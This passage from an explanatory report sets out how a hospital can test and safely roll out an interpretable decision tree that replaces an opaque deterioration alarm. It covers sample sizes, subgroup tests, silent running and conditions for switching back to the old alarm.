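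Comparing the surrogate with the opaque alarm shows what patients would gain or lose from the switch. Comparing it with the directly trained tree shows whether copying the alarm was worthwhile. If the two trees do equally well, the directly trained one is the better choice, because the hospital can update it from new outcomes after the alarm's licence ends. If neither tree is better than NEWS2, the hospital has little reason to introduce a new tool. The rules above don't require a comparison with an interpretable model, though Rudin's proposed laws would make one matter legally.

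Records from a period when the alarm was in use can make the surrogate look too good. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 patients would deteriorate after a warning from the alarm alone, and 20 after a warning from the tree alone. Staff respond to the alarm and prevent ten of the 30 deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations for each model, although the alarm was better. The hospital can avoid this by using records from before it installed the alarm, or from similar hospitals that never had one. If it has no such records, clinicians can review the patients who recovered after an alarm and judge which had been in danger.

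### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the test set contains n patients who deteriorated. The alarm alone caught a of them, the tree alone caught b, and the two models gave the same answer for the rest. The tree's loss of sensitivity is then (a − b)/n, and the approximate 95% interval is

(a − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

If the models differ on 50 of 1,000 patients and the disagreements split evenly, the loss is zero and the margin is

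1.96 × √50 / 1,000 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

| Patients who deteriorated | Caught only by the alarm | Caught only by the tree | Tree's loss, in points (95% interval) | Excludes a two-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 (−1.4 to 1.4) | Yes |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | No |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) | No |

If the tree and the alarm disagree on 50 of 1,000 patients, the tree passes when no more than 28 of those 50 are patients the alarm caught and the tree missed. A tree exactly as sensitive as the alarm would pass about 84% of the time, and one two percentage points less sensitive would pass about 2.5% of the time.

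Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise. If the hospital instead tested each model on a different set of 1,000 deteriorating patients, and each caught 80%, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 3.5 points, so the test could not rule out a two-point loss.

One thousand deteriorations is a lot for a single hospital. At the rate in the study by Edelson and colleagues, the hospital would need records of about 22,000 stays to see that many. The seven campuses in that study had more than 16,000 deteriorations in total.

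### When a group is too small

A group with only 100 deteriorating patients can't pass the two-point test. If the models differ on 5% of them, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. Ruling out a two-point loss would take about 480 such patients, assuming each model is right in half of the cases where they differ. If one patient in ten belongs to the group, finding 480 takes records of more than 100,000 stays.

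If the tree fails the test for a group, the hospital still doesn't know whether the tree is worse for that group. The hospital could pool records with other hospitals, or keep the opaque alarm for that group until it has more evidence. It could also set a wider limit for small groups, but it would then accept a greater risk of harm to those patients, and should say so.

Requiring a tree to pass the same test in every group can also rule out a good tree. Suppose there are ten separate groups, each with 1,000 deteriorating patients and 50 disagreements. A tree as sensitive as the alarm in every group would pass each test about 84% of the time, but it would pass all ten only about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). The hospital should decide before testing how to handle a failure in one group, for example by collecting more records for that group and testing again.

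A surrogate tree that passes on pooled records from five hospitals may still fail badly at one of them, so each hospital's results need a separate check before the tree is used there.

### Reviewing disagreements

The calculation treats all missed patients alike, but a patient who moves to intensive care as a precaution suffers less harm than one who dies on the ward without warning. Clinicians should therefore review the patients on whom the models disagreed, including some who didn't deteriorate.

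The reviewers should first see the patient's readings without either model's output and judge whether an alarm was necessary, so that they don't simply agree with the model they prefer. Two clinicians should review each case independently, using written criteria, because the doctors in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues disagreed so much about which parts of a model to keep. The reviewers can then try to find the branch of the tree responsible for each serious mistake.

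If the engineer changes a branch after this review, the hospital has to test the tree again on new patients. The engineer now knows the answers for the old ones, so a good score on them would prove little.

### Running the tree silently

Past records can't show how the tree will behave with live data. If a nurse takes a blood sample at nine and the result arrives at noon, the old record may store the result as if staff had known it at nine. In live use, the tree would have to run without that result until noon.

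The hospital should therefore run the tree on current patients without showing staff its output, while they continue to rely on the old alarm. Engineers can check for missing values, delays, crashes and unexpected numbers of alarms. At 1,000 patients a month, a three-month run would include about 138 deteriorations. That is too few to repeat the accuracy test, which would take nearly 22 months, but three months is long enough to expose many common technical faults.

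If the silent run goes well, the hospital could switch one ward at a time, in random order, and compare patients' outcomes on wards with the new alarm and wards with the old one. This is the first step that measures whether the tree changes those outcomes, because until then staff haven't responded to it.

### Switching back

Before the first ward switches, the hospital should agree on what would make it return to the old alarm. Possible conditions include:

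- more than 80 disagreements per 1,000 patients with the old alarm, which keeps running in the background
- any patient with dangerously low oxygen for whom the tree raises no alarm, if the tree has a rule that should make this impossible
- more false alarms than the limit set before the test.

A named person must have the authority to switch back, including at night and at weekends. The hospital also needs to keep the alarm's licence and data connections until the trial period ends, and staff should practise switching back at least once.

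The old alarm isn't always a safe fallback, because a new disease could make both models unreliable. Staff should therefore also be ready to use NEWS2 and their own judgement.

Small losses from repeated replacements can also add up to more than the limit. If the hospital replaced its model five times and each new one lost 1.5 points compared with the last, it could lose 7.5 points in total without any single replacement exceeding the two-point limit. The hospital should compare every new version with the model it replaces and with either the original alarm's results or a fixed minimum sensitivity. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one that has a change plan, FDA rules require it to use the version from before any changes under the plan.

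### Evidence from real replacements

A hospital that had already replaced an opaque alarm with a simpler one could provide better evidence than any test on old records, because it could compare how patients fared before and after the change. None of the closest cases discussed so far offers such a comparison. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their surrogate only on existing discharge summaries, Bastani and colleagues' trees controlled only games and simulated machines, and the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their neural networks before using them on patients.

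Change plans could make future replacements easier to study. The FDA recommends that public summaries of authorised devices describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance a new version must reach. If a manufacturer used such a plan to replace an opaque model with a surrogate, outsiders could find out what standard the surrogate had to meet. They would still need hospital results to learn whether patients did better or worse.
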